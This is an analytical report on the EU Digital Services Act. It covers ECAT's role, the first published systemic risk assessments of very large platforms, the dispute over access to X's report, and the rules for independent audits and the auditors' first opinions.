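# The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and the Review of Platform Risk Assessments and Audits

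## The required reports and ECAT's role

The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation 2022/2065, is the European Union's law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Every year the companies that run these services must assess the harm the services may do to society, take steps to reduce it, and pay an outside organisation to audit them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises them. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), a scientific unit inside the Commission, gives it technical help.

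The law starts with each company's reports on itself, since the company knows its systems best. The usefulness of those reports depends on how well the auditor, the regulator and the public can check them.

### The yearly cycle

A service comes under these rules when the Commission designates it a "very large online platform" or a "very large online search engine" (both called "very large platforms" here), based solely on its number of users. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists American, Chinese and European companies among those designated, including Meta, Google, TikTok, Temu, Booking.com and Zalando. Kitson (2026), in *Brussels places ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act*, reported in September that the Commission had since designated ChatGPT, which has 159 million monthly users, as a search engine.

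The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. By then it must have completed its first risk assessment under Article 34, and it must repeat the exercise at least once a year. It also owes an extra assessment before it launches any function likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. The adopted text, as the Council of the European Union published it, lists four categories of systemic risk that every assessment must include:

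- the spread of illegal content through the service;
- actual or foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights, in particular human dignity, private life, data protection, freedom of expression and media pluralism, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection;
- actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- actual or foreseeable negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

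"Illegal content" covers any information that breaks EU or national law, including information about the sale of products. Both a terrorist video and an online shop's listing for a banned toy count.

Article 34(2) requires the company to consider whether and how five things influence the risks: its recommender systems (the algorithms that choose and order what a user sees) and other algorithms, its content moderation, its terms and conditions and how it enforces them, its systems for selecting and showing advertisements, and its data practices. It must also analyse deliberate manipulation of the service, for instance by automated accounts, and the speed at which illegal content can spread, and take regional and linguistic differences into account. A count of illegal posts would not be enough, because the assessment must cover how the design of the service contributes to the risks. The company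 has to weigh severity and probability, but Article 34 provides no scale, metric or template for doing so.

The company must then adopt mitigation measures under Article 35, which must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and fit the specific risks it has found. The article gives eleven examples, including changing the interface, testing and adapting a recommender system, handling notices about illegal content faster, and age verification. The company chooses which measures to use, but it must give particular consideration to their effects on fundamental rights. For example, a filter that reduces a risk in the first category can create one in the second by removing too much lawful speech.

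Article 37 requires the company to pay an outside organisation to audit it at least once a year. The audit covers compliance with the DSA's entire chapter on due diligence, including the risk assessment and mitigation measures, and with any commitments the company has made under EU codes of conduct. The auditor may not sell the company related non-audit services in the twelve months before or after the audit. It may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. It must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or explain why it cannot reach one. A separate Commission regulation, available on EUR-Lex, governs the audit methods and templates.

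Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe. The company then has one month to respond formally by adopting an audit implementation report. It can decline a recommendation, but it must justify the refusal and set out any alternative measures it has taken.

The company must send all of these documents "without undue delay" to the Commission and to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in its EU country of establishment. Under Article 42 it must also publish them within three months of receiving the audit report. The documents are the risk assessment results, the mitigation measures, the audit report, the audit implementation report and information about any consultations that supported the assessment.

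The deadlines mean a long wait for the public. The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and their duties began in late August that year. Their first audit reports were due between 28 August and 4 September 2024, which put the publication deadline at the end of November or the first days of December, about nineteen months after designation. On the same schedule, ChatGPT's first risk assessment would come around January 2027, and its publication deadline would fall in spring 2028.

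The first year's assessments may never be published, because the duty to publish starts with the first audit. The companies of the 2023 group had to write an assessment that year but had to publish only the one for 2024. The Commission "encourages" them to release the earlier one, but has been less open itself. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the Commission received the first assessment by X, formerly Twitter, on 14 September 2023 and took the position that a general presumption of non-disclosure covered such a report. After her team inspected the document, the Ombudsman took the preliminary view that this position was unreasonable and amounted to maladministration. The Commission kept to its position and added that it needed to protect the purpose of the independent audit.

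### What a company may black out

Article 42(5) allows a company to remove information from the public versions if publishing it might disclose confidential information of the company or its users, create significant security vulnerabilities, undermine public security, or harm users. The Commission and the national regulator still receive the complete reports, along with a statement of reasons for the removals. Outside researchers may therefore have rather less information than Commission officials.

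The Commission reads these grounds narrowly. Its *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports*, online by April 2025, sets out a three-part test from EU case law that each passage must meet to count as confidential. The information must be known to only a limited number of people, its disclosure must be liable to cause serious harm, and the interest at stake must deserve protection when weighed against the public's interest in reading it. A company cannot claim confidentiality for a whole risk assessment or rely on generic claims. Where it is "absolutely necessary", the company may paraphrase instead. The Commission may treat an unjustified redaction as an infringement of the DSA.

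The European Commission tightened this further in its updated Q&A. Companies should now mark each cut visibly, for example with a black bar, because "silent redactions" hide the fact that anything is missing. They must also give a statement of reasons for cuts in the audit and audit implementation reports, a requirement the earlier version mentioned only for risk assessments. They should also publish the extra assessments they made before launching new functions. All this is guidance. Article 42(5) itself provides only that the company "may remove" the information, so the visible-marking rule rests on the Commission's reading of the law's purpose.

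The update also clarifies that a company must publish its latest risk assessment, even if the auditor examined an earlier period. This gives readers the most recent information, but the assessment and audit report published together may cover different years. The Commission answers that the assessment and audit report for a given year will both "eventually" be public. It describes comparing the two as the purpose of the publishing cycle, but readers who want to do so may have to wait for the next round.

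### What makes a risk "systemic"

The DSA does not define "systemic risk", the term on which the assessments depend. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, contrast it with two other EU laws that do. Financial regulation defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. The AI Act ties its definition to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The DSA only lists systemic risks in Article 34(1), and critics whom Hacker and colleagues cite complain that this leaves the term's meaning open to political pressure and to bargaining by the platforms.

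Amazon disputed the meaning of "systemic risks" when it challenged the designation of its online store. It argued that trouble at one bank can spread through the system because banks depend on one another, but that online marketplaces do not depend on one another, so they form no system and cannot pose systemic risks. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, rejected this argument in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), decided on 19 November. It held that the DSA is concerned with "systemic risks to society as a whole", in so far as these could affect a significant part of the EU's population, whether or not platforms are connected to each other. A platform's reach matters because a dangerous product on a store with more users can get to more buyers.

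In *What makes a risk "systemic"?*, a commentary for the DSA Observatory, Palumbo calls this the first substantial interpretation of the term by the EU courts and thinks it gives regulators usable criteria, scale and impact. That seems a little generous. The judges were asked whether the legislature could lawfully impose these duties on large marketplaces, and they looked only for a "manifest error" in its reasoning. They were not reviewing any company's risk assessment. The passages on systemic risk don't specify how many people a harm must affect, or how severely, before a company has to cover it in its report.

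The judgment also leaves unclear whether the four categories are a complete list. Under Article 34(1), an assessment "shall include" them, and Hacker and colleagues take the list to be open-ended. Palumbo leans towards a closed list because the judges mention only the listed risks and, on his reading, avoid the word "include". The judges do use the word in three consecutive paragraphs, but only while going through the categories one by one, so this is weak evidence either way. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, takes the safer view that the judges referred to the listed risks because those were the ones that mattered in the case, and did not decide the question. The question matters in practice because the list does not name the environmental effects of a digital service, one of Hacker and colleagues' test cases, and a company that reads the list as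 closed has a reason to leave them out.

Stanescu and Palumbo disagree more sharply about banking law. Stanescu accepts that a DSA risk need not spread from firm to firm, but argues that the DSA still supervises platforms the way EU law supervises banks, with extra duties for the largest firms and intervention before the damage is done. The comparison explains why the DSA requires yearly assessments, but it doesn't help much in deciding what belongs in one. Amazon has appealed to the Court of Justice, and according to Peers the Commission has cross-appealed, so even the part that the General Court settled may change.

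### ECAT and the division of powers

The Commission inaugurated ECAT in Seville on 18 April 2023 so that it would have people who could test recommender systems and judge whether companies had described them accurately. The unit belongs to the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. According to Invest in Spain's *Seville Opens European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency Headquarters*, it moved into premises the JRC already had in the city. ECAT works closely with DG CONNECT, the Commission department that enforces the DSA against very large platforms. It is therefore part of the regulator and has no separate legal standing as a watchdog.

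ECAT's staff combines data scientists, AI experts, social scientists and lawyers, and its head of unit is Alberto Pena Fernández. Neither the Commission's launch announcement nor ECAT's description of itself gives the number of staff. Technology Times, a Pakistani news site, reported that ECAT planned to have 30 to 40 people and received more than 500 applications in its first recruitment drive. That report is weak evidence of the original plan and doesn't show how many people work there now.

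According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *About ECAT* (2026), the unit supports enforcement by inspecting algorithmic systems, running technical tests to understand how they work, and advising on procedures for giving regulators and researchers access to data. It also researches the long-term effects of algorithms on society and ways to identify and measure systemic risks and their mitigation. ECAT stays in contact with outside researchers, including through a yearly workshop. The call for contributions to the third, the *ECAT Research Workshop 2026*, set the theme of how generative AI is changing platforms and their risks.

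That list of tasks does not explicitly include reviewing the companies' risk assessment reports. The launch announcement, the European Commission's *DSA enforcement* (2023), describes this role most clearly. It called ECAT's expertise "crucial" for a thorough analysis of the companies' transparency reports and risk self-assessments, and for inspections "whenever required by the Commission". This was a statement of intent, made before any company had submitted a report.

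ECAT's description of itself appeared on Knowledge4Policy, a Commission website for research and policy, on a page dated 31 August 2026. It gives the unit's tasks, head, place within the JRC and link with DG CONNECT in the same words as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *About ECAT* on the unit's older website. The text therefore gives no evidence that the change of website reflects a reorganisation.

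Sundorph and Pena Fernandez (2024), in a JRC publication, describe ECAT as contributing expertise to the Commission's "exclusive supervisory and enforcement role" over the systemic duties of very large platforms. Only the Commission can find that a company has breached these duties. Peers puts the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide annual turnover, but the Commission can also close a case without a fine by accepting binding commitments from the company. Companies write the risk assessments and choose the measures. Auditors give opinions, and a negative one obliges the company to respond but does not establish a breach. The European Board for Digital Services, where national regulators sit, publishes a yearly report with the Commission on the most prominent risks and on good practice in reducing them.

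The Commission also holds the powers that ECAT's work depends on. Companies must keep the documents supporting a risk assessment for at least three years and provide them if the Commission asks. Under Article 40, the Commission can demand the data it needs to check compliance and require a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. Articles 34 to 42 assign tasks to companies, auditors, researchers, national regulators, the Board and the Commission, but do not mention ECAT. A finding by ECAT's scientists that a company has understated a risk binds the company only once the Commission has made it part of a decision.

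## The first published risk assessments

By late 2024 the Commission had designated 25 services, and 19 of them published risk assessments between 22 November and 4 December 2024, the first available to the public. Pornhub, Temu, Shein and others had later deadlines because the Commission had designated them later.

Most of the reports were already more than a year old when they were published. The Commission expected the 2024 assessments, but Albert (2024), in *DSA risk assessment reports*, found that most of the reports the companies released were from 2023. Booking.com, Zalando and Pinterest published both years, while Meta, AliExpress and Wikipedia published only 2024. X's report described its services as they stood around 31 July 2023, sixteen months before publication. Platforms can change their measures in the meantime. X listed its blocking feature as a protection against gender-based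 violence, but the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) notes that in 2024 X began letting blocked accounts see a user's public posts.

A Commission representative told a workshop that companies should publish their most recent assessment, but Albert suspected that the platforms had understood the rule in different ways. Google apparently still reads it differently. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2024* (2025), from January 2025, has a note on its cover that the company is publishing "voluntarily" and earlier than Article 42(4) requires. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025), from December 2025, has the same note.

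TikTok and X blacked out blocks of text. Most of the other reports had no visible cuts, though Albert could not tell whether the public versions matched those sent to regulators. He also passed on a more cynical explanation, that the reports were too vague to contain anything worth hiding. Nearly all the reports were PDFs, ranging from under 40 pages for LinkedIn to over 200 for Snapchat. YouTube's assessment was part of a larger volume on Google's services. Only Wikipedia published its report as a web page, so anyone comparing the reports by computer first had to extract the text from the others.

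### One risk in YouTube's report

In its 2023 assessment, released in this first round, Google included the risk that YouTube "stimulates behavioural addictions in children". *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* (Bernard, 2024) describes how the company handled such risks.

Google began by dividing the DSA's four categories into 40 specific risks, using the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, international human rights texts and its own earlier human rights assessments. It published the full list in an annex. Almost half of the risks concern the "design and functioning" of Google's services. The addiction risk belongs with these because Google attributes it to YouTube's interface and features.

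Google next estimated the "inherent" risk, meaning how severe and likely the harm would be if the company did nothing about it. Google conceded that this step is "necessarily theoretical, imprecise, and abstract", because it has had safeguards for years. It published no table of the scores. It described some risks with phrases such as "significant inherent risk" and gave no level for many others.

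Google then listed its measures against addiction in children: "Take a Break" notifications, bedtime reminders, and switching off autoplay (which starts the next video by itself) in the YouTube Kids app and on accounts that parents supervise. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group found no explanation in either the assessment or the audit report of how anyone had evaluated whether these measures work.

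Google's last step was to assess the "residual" risk, the risk that remains once the measures are in place. It again published no table, so readers cannot see how much the reminders are supposed to have reduced the risk of addiction. Bernard reports that the auditor, EY, recommended that Google keep enough information for an auditor to repeat the scoring, which suggests that Google's internal records had not been good enough for that. Google promised better explanations in its 2025 assessment.

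In *Measuring Risk II*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) read that assessment for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, and still found no figures on how many people use the reminders or what effect they have. They also cite internal YouTube communications, released in a US lawsuit, which suggest that the company had not evaluated whether screen-time reminders help people manage their use. If that is right, the assessment lacked evidence for this measure because Google had none, not because Google withheld it.

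Other companies published more of their scoring, or scored differently. Meta rated 122 risks for Facebook, before and after its measures, and grouped them into 19 "problem areas". TikTok scored only the residual risk, so readers cannot see how much it thinks its measures help. It then sorted the risks into priority tiers. Reich and Calabrese (2025), in *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes*, noticed that TikTok put elections in the top tier while describing their impact as moderate. A high probability may explain the ranking, but it's hard to know because TikTok did not consistently publish its severity and probability scores.

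### What the reviewers found

Three civil-society and academic reviews appeared in the spring of 2025. The Coordination Group, an alliance of civil-society organisations, read the reports on six services: Google Search, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. It took most of its examples from children's mental health, media pluralism and gender-based violence. Reich and Calabrese, writing for the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy, reviewed the reports on the same six services but covered only risks to elections and public debate. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) is a four-page brief on the whole first round, with examples from five services. All three are critical readings of published text and have no repeatable scoring method. They also cover many of the same reports,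 so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Reviewers did give the companies some credit. The Knight-Georgetown Institute called the first round an important step towards transparency, since large platforms had never reported on how their services might contribute to these risks. The Coordination Group praised Google for openly naming addiction in children, and TikTok for using the same table for every risk. Reich and Calabrese liked the clear structure of X's report and its use of research, though they had doubts about the studies X chose. Bernard thought Facebook's report was useful because it names many internal tools and procedures that regulators and journalists now know to ask about.

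The complaint about missing metrics is the best supported. The Coordination Group found that most of the data in the six reports was already public, and that the companies' claims about their measures could not be verified. It reports two replies from unnamed platforms. One is that the data is often sensitive, because it contains trade secrets or could help people abuse the service. The other is that the DSA does not explicitly require them to publish it.

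The Group answered the first reply with a long list of figures that it thinks companies could safely release, such as how many users have changed a default setting. Where the exact weight of a signal in a recommender system is a trade secret, the company could publish only which quarter of the range it falls in. The second reply has some merit, because Article 34 prescribes no metric. But Article 35 requires measures to be "effective", and if a company publishes no results, the public has to trust its claim that they are.

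The reviewers also complained that companies overlook the design of their own products and blame misuse by users. The criticism applies to some companies much more than others. Meta framed nearly all of Facebook's risks as the result of people breaking its rules, and Bernard found that it left out or barely mentioned excessive use, lost sleep and beauty filters. Meta's report on Instagram was almost word for word the same, despite Instagram's younger audience, and the ratings differed in only three of the 19 problem areas. Snap spent seven pages on well-being but, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, did not consider how its Quick Add feature could recommend adults to minors. X acknowledged that heavy use of social media may increase the risk of depression and self-harm, but the measure it cited in response, a ban on posts that encourage suicide or self-harm, does not address heavy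 use.

Google's report is the one reviewers disagree about. Bernard credits Google with treating design as a source of risk, while Reich and Calabrese found that it mostly described misuse by "highly motivated bad actors". They were reading different parts of the report. Google's list of 40 risks covers design, but on elections it wrote mainly about disinformation and said very little about how its recommender systems affect political debate.

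The Coordination Group cites an experiment by the campaign group CCDH, which simulated a 13-year-old in Ireland watching a video about eating disorders for the first time. One in three of the videos that YouTube then recommended contained harmful content on the subject. The experiment simulated only one user, so it can't establish how often YouTube recommends such videos to real children. Google could measure that, and its risk assessment would be the natural place to publish the results.

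The evidence on consultation is thinner. Reich and Calabrese report that companies often met civil society only at a few shared workshops, and rarely consulted election specialists individually, even when the specialists contacted them first. Reich and Calabrese belong to the community that wanted to be consulted, so they know who was left out but are hardly neutral about it. Google hired the human rights consultancy BSR and the accountancy firm KPMG to help design its method, and listed its consultations in an annex. In most cases, readers cannot find out whether anything an outsider said changed a score or a measure.

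### Later rounds

A year later, Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy repeated their exercise on the reports from late 2025 and added LinkedIn. In *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), they rated each company from "very weak" to "very strong" on four points: whether it examined its own design, how broadly it understood public debate, whether outsiders could assess its measures, and how open it was about its teams and consultations. No company scored above "limited", the middle of the scale, on any point. Meta scored "very weak" on whether outsiders could assess its measures, and the other four companies scored "weak".

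The ratings rest on the reviewers' judgement, and the reviewers do not explain how they turned the answers to their questions into grades. Some of the questions cover more than the law requires, such as whether an assessment includes statistics on the variety of political content users see. Still, the two organisations noticed differences between the platforms. LinkedIn considered whether its design might make harm worse, and X discussed more kinds of risk than its competitors.

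In March 2026, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments*, which compares the 2023, 2024 and 2025 reports for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, with a focus on fundamental rights. ECNL found that the reports had become easier to read. Most first-round reports had no separate section on fundamental rights, but by the third round all except YouTube's had one. Companies also acknowledged more often that measures against one risk, such as automatically removing posts, can harm freedom of expression.

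The evidence had hardly improved. TikTok rated the residual risk to fundamental rights as a whole "medium", without separate ratings for privacy, free expression or any other right. X explained how it sorts risks into tiers but not the criteria for each tier. Facebook listed the subjects on which it had collected outside feedback but did not report the feedback itself.

ECNL also compared the assessments with figures that the companies publish elsewhere. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 of the 483,750 moderation decisions that users complained about, just over half. TikTok reinstated about 43% of the items in its complaints, while reporting that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, and ECNL does not know how many of the removals were automatic. X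 concluded that its "restricted reach" labels were about 99% accurate because users appealed about 2% of the labelled posts and it reversed its decision in 1% of those appeals. This wrongly treats everyone who did not appeal as having agreed with the label. Companies should resolve such questions in their risk assessments, but ECNL found that none of them had tried.

### What the companies measure internally

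Documents from US lawsuits show that at least some of the missing figures exist. Families, school districts and state governments are suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube over harm to minors, and the courts have released internal company records. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares these records with the 2025 assessments by Meta and TikTok.

TikTok presents its screen-time tools as a mitigation measure. According to its internal figures for January 2024 to January 2025, use of the daily limit reminder, which is on by default, was between 77% and 91%, but only about 1.5% of users had turned on screen-time breaks. TikTok's managers had approved the tools on condition that they cut the time people spent in the app by no more than 5%. For the most active tenth of 13- to 17-year-olds, who spent over four hours a day in the app, a 5% cut would be about 12 minutes.

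Meta's assessment for Instagram highlights Family Center, which lets parents supervise a child's account. Meta said in the litigation that 0.38% of young US users were enrolled in it in March 2025. According to an internal Instagram presentation, notifications triggered a third of teenagers' sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. Meta's assessments do not focus on whether notifications encourage excessive use.

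These documents are limited as evidence about Europe. Most concern American users, many are undated, and some are older than the features described in the assessments. The plaintiffs selected much of the material, and the companies object that they have not yet had a full chance to present their own evidence. So 0.38% should not be taken as the rate of parental supervision in the EU. The documents are much better evidence that TikTok and Meta count who uses their safety tools and test the effects. Chapman and Steinberg found almost none of this information in the assessments. TikTok instead gave totals, such as the 2.6 million EU users who had filtered out a keyword or hashtag, which do not show whether the filter works.

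### The dispute over X's first report

The Commission holds the complete assessments, so a journalist asked it for X's first report under the EU's law on public access to documents. He made the request in September 2023, two weeks after X had submitted the report. The Commission refused in November, citing the need to protect X's commercial interests. In December it opened a formal investigation of X, partly because of the report's contents. When it confirmed the refusal in June 2024, it added that disclosure would harm this investigation. It relied on a general presumption against disclosure, so it did not check which passages of the report were sensitive.

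X published its own redacted version of the report that autumn, and the dispute was then about the redactions. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman recommended that the Commission examine the report passage by passage, including what X had redacted, and release as much as possible.

The Commission declined, arguing that a risk assessment becomes part of its case file on the company, and that case files have their own rules on access and professional secrecy. It said that releasing a report before the company had published it would take away the company's right to redact it. If the company did not answer a consultation, Commission officials would have to decide what was sensitive, and the company might sue. The Commission also classed the wish to check whether a platform obeys the DSA as a private interest, so it saw no public interest to weigh against secrecy. It added that it had not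 contested X's redactions.

The Ombudsman rejected these arguments. The DSA requires companies to publish these reports whether or not an investigation is under way, so X could not expect all of its report to stay secret. She reasoned that if the Commission could refuse access because a company might not answer, it would never have to release any document that an outsider had written. Scrutiny of platforms is also a public matter because they can enable serious violations of fundamental rights. The Commission's position also seemed to her to conflict with the access law, which requires EU institutions to assess each requested document individually.

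On 7 May 2026 the Ombudsman closed the case with a finding of maladministration. She cannot order the Commission to release a document, and the journalist was left with the version that X had redacted.

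## The audit rules and the first audits

Companies choose and pay their auditors, but the auditors can see far more than the public. They receive the complete risk assessment, including the parts the company blacks out, and they can question staff and test systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), adopted in October 2023, sets out how auditors must work. The regulation does not mention ECAT, and there is no record of ECAT contributing to it.

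### From the company's files to an opinion

Article 5 of the Delegated Regulation requires the company to describe its internal controls before the auditor starts. These are the measures and tests it uses to make sure it complies with each duty. The description must include all past and present measurements and the "benchmarks" the company uses to judge its compliance. The company must also explain the relevant algorithms and how they interact. During the audit, it must give access to data, staff, premises and testing environments.

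The auditor then sets the audit criteria, the standards for deciding whether the company has met a duty. Under Article 10 it must base them on the controls and benchmarks the company has handed over. For example, the DSA requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a timely manner, and Facebook's benchmark for this is 72 hours. The auditor also sets a materiality threshold, which is how large an error must be to affect its conclusion.

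Article 10 distinguishes between analysing information and running tests, which Article 2 defines as "measurements, experiments or other checks". The auditor must always test the company's internal controls. It must test whether the company actually complies, including how its algorithms behave, only if it has "reasonable doubts" or considers a test necessary. An auditor could therefore test whether a company reviews changes to its recommender system without testing what the system recommends.

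Reasonable doubts can come from, among other things, the auditor's professional scepticism, outside indications such as a report by the Board or guidance from the Commission, or events during the audit, such as a crisis. The regulation's preamble goes further than Article 10. It states that audits of algorithmic systems should include tests, and suggests scraping data from the live service or trying to trick the system. But the preamble only helps to interpret the articles and creates no duties of its own.

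For risk assessments, Article 13 requires the auditor to analyse how the company identified each risk and judged its probability and severity, and whether it did so appropriately. The auditor must also examine the company's sources, whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected, and how it decided which new functions needed an extra assessment before launch.

Article 14 requires the auditor to analyse whether the company's mitigation measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", partly by comparing how the company dealt with the risk before and after it introduced the measures. The auditor must also consider the measures listed in the DSA that the company chose not to take.

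The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty with "reasonable assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence. The conclusion is "positive" if the company complied, "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor has remarks on the company's benchmarks or suggests improvements, and "negative" if it did not comply. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the company's DSA duties negative. Under Article 8(8), an auditor that cannot reach reasonable assurance must explain why. Auditors call this a disclaimer of opinion.

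### The first opinions

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* compares the auditors' conclusions on Articles 34 and 35, the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Most were positive or positive with comments. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, all under investigation by the Commission, received disclaimers of opinion, and only X received negative conclusions.

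The auditors' recommendations on these two articles were mostly about paperwork. The audits of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for instance, recommended clearer internal rules on when a new function needs an extra risk assessment, but did not name a function that should have had one.

Auditors were stricter where they could count something. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examines all 19 reports, focusing on the duties to publish information about content moderation. Zalando's auditor recalculated figures in the company's transparency report and got different numbers. YouTube had sent 14% of its explanations of moderation decisions to the Commission's public database later than its own four-day benchmark. Booking.com met only 33 of the 80 requirements that applied to it, and its auditor could not reach a conclusion on 30 others. Outsiders could hardly have found most of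 these errors in information that the law requires.

The number of services that broke at least one rule is less clear. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, every first-round report except Wikipedia's contained a negative conclusion. Zornetta's overview lists breaches at only eight services. It labels some cases "partly compliant", a category the Delegated Regulation does not have, including some in which a platform left out information it had to publish. Compact probably counts these cases as negative. The overview also shows no breach at Zalando, although the article describes one.

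### What EY inspected at YouTube

For YouTube's risk assessment, EY inspected the scoring criteria and the reasons Google gave for the probability and severity of each risk. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel found no sign that EY questioned the criteria or made its own estimate of any risk. The audit can therefore support the claim that Google had a method for rating the risk of addiction in children, but it provides little evidence of whether the rating was right.

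EY did more on the recommender system. It read documentation and code, and confirmed that the main parameters matched Google's public description. It also compared YouTube's recommendations before and after a change in the user's settings. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, considers this the most robust check among the recommender audits he compared, some of which seem to have been done entirely at a desk. EY concluded that the settings affected the recommendations, but it did not report by how much. It declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms.

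EY used small samples when it checked individual records. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, quote its rule of thumb, which was to test 25 items if there were more than 250, and at least 15 more if one of them showed a problem. If a process goes wrong one time in twenty, a random sample of 25 would still contain no errors about 28% of the time. A 5% error rate across a million moderation decisions means 50,000 mistakes.

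### The auditors' reasons

Holznagel criticizes the first audits in an article published in June 2025. He argues that the auditors skipped duties under investigation, avoided interpreting the law, did little testing, checked the procedure of risk assessments instead of their content, and gave no opinion on recommender systems. He read most of the reports but takes his examples mainly from EY's audits of Facebook and YouTube.

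EY had agreed with Meta that it would not give opinions on legal interpretation. For its Facebook audit criteria, it mostly copied the text of the DSA and added Meta's definitions of unclear terms. Holznagel objects that an auditor who does this checks compliance with the company's reading of the law. Companies' readings vary a lot. For example, the DSA requires the choice between recommender systems to be "directly and easily accessible". Chapman found that Pinterest defined this as a pop-up and a single click, while Snap only required the tools to be available to all users. TikTok blacked out its definition.

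The auditors can fairly reply that Article 10 tells them to start from the company's benchmarks. Under the preamble, a company that complies by its own benchmarks should receive a "positive with comments" conclusion even when the auditor has remarks on those benchmarks. Zornetta reports that large audit firms had warned the Commission during its consultation that leaving the criteria to auditors would make audits harder to compare and might undermine their independence. Holznagel doesn't blame the regulation, because the DSA itself requires an audit of compliance with the DSA. He is right that the DSA ranks higher, but he understates the Commission's responsibility, since its own rules pushed auditors towards the companies' definitions.

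Holznagel wanted auditors to test the platforms by using them, with test accounts and large numbers of trial notices. EY tested whether Facebook confirms receipt of a notice by inspecting "a submission". Zornetta found that auditors relied mainly on testing, but counts checks on a sample of records as tests. The auditors can point out that Article 10 requires tests of compliance only when they have reasonable doubts. Holznagel argues that researchers, journalists and whistleblowers had already given auditors many reasons to doubt whether platforms had properly assessed their recommender systems.

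The auditors' focus on procedure also has some basis in the rules, because most of Article 13 is about how a company assessed its risks. Holznagel concedes that the wording is ambiguous, but it seems less ambiguous than he allows. The auditor must also analyse whether the company identified its risks "appropriately" and, under Article 14, whether its measures are effective. An auditor can't settle these questions by confirming that a document exists. Albert gives a better excuse, which is that nobody had yet established what a good risk assessment looks like. Any judgement would therefore have been subjective, and most auditors avoided making one.

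EY, KPMG and Deloitte all refused to give assurance on the algorithms themselves. EY explained that algorithms may not always work as intended and may contain their programmers' biases. Holznagel sees these as reasons to look more closely. EY's caution makes sense for the duty to describe a recommender system, since an auditor can check the description without vouching for everything the system does. It makes much less sense for Article 34, which requires the company to assess how the system's design influences the risks.

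### Disclaimers of opinion and the two audits of X

EY skipped 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, and KPMG skipped six in its audit of TikTok, because the Commission was investigating whether the platforms complied with them. Both firms were following a position paper from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The paper advises auditors, in many cases, to give no conclusion on a duty that the Commission is already investigating, on the grounds that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert thinks the auditors also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

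Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 of the DSA that allows auditors to skip a duty for this reason. EY also could not cite a lack of cooperation, since it reported that Meta had cooperated fully. Article 8(8) of the Delegated Regulation does let an auditor explain why it cannot reach a conclusion, which gives the practice some legal basis. But auditors need high confidence to reach a conclusion, rather than certainty. The Commission may hold evidence that auditors have not seen about any platform, even one it is not investigating. If that possibility were enough, auditors could refuse to give an opinion on almost anything.

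FTI Consulting departed from the Group's approach by concluding that X had breached Articles 34(2) and 35(1), even though the Commission was already investigating X, partly over systemic risks. It found basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and data practices. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it. FTI also criticised X's assessment of its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, which leaves more borderline posts online but limits their spread. X had treated the policy only as a mitigation measure and had not considered whether leaving the posts up created risks.

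These findings concerned what X could show its auditor, so they depended little on what the Commission knew. The European Contact Group's argument is stronger against positive conclusions, because evidence the auditor has not seen can overturn them. For example, FTI found that X gave researchers the access to public data that the DSA requires, while the Commission had reached the opposite preliminary view.

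FTI's audit was bolder than the others on systemic risk but not more thorough throughout, and FTI made other questionable choices. It accepted that X had properly sent its moderation decisions to the Commission's database, although X's transparency report listed 19,828 automated actions for breaches of its terms of service and, as Zornetta notes, the database contained no decision by X marked as automated. FTI also planned to test X's recommender system but, according to Chapman, lacked the resources.

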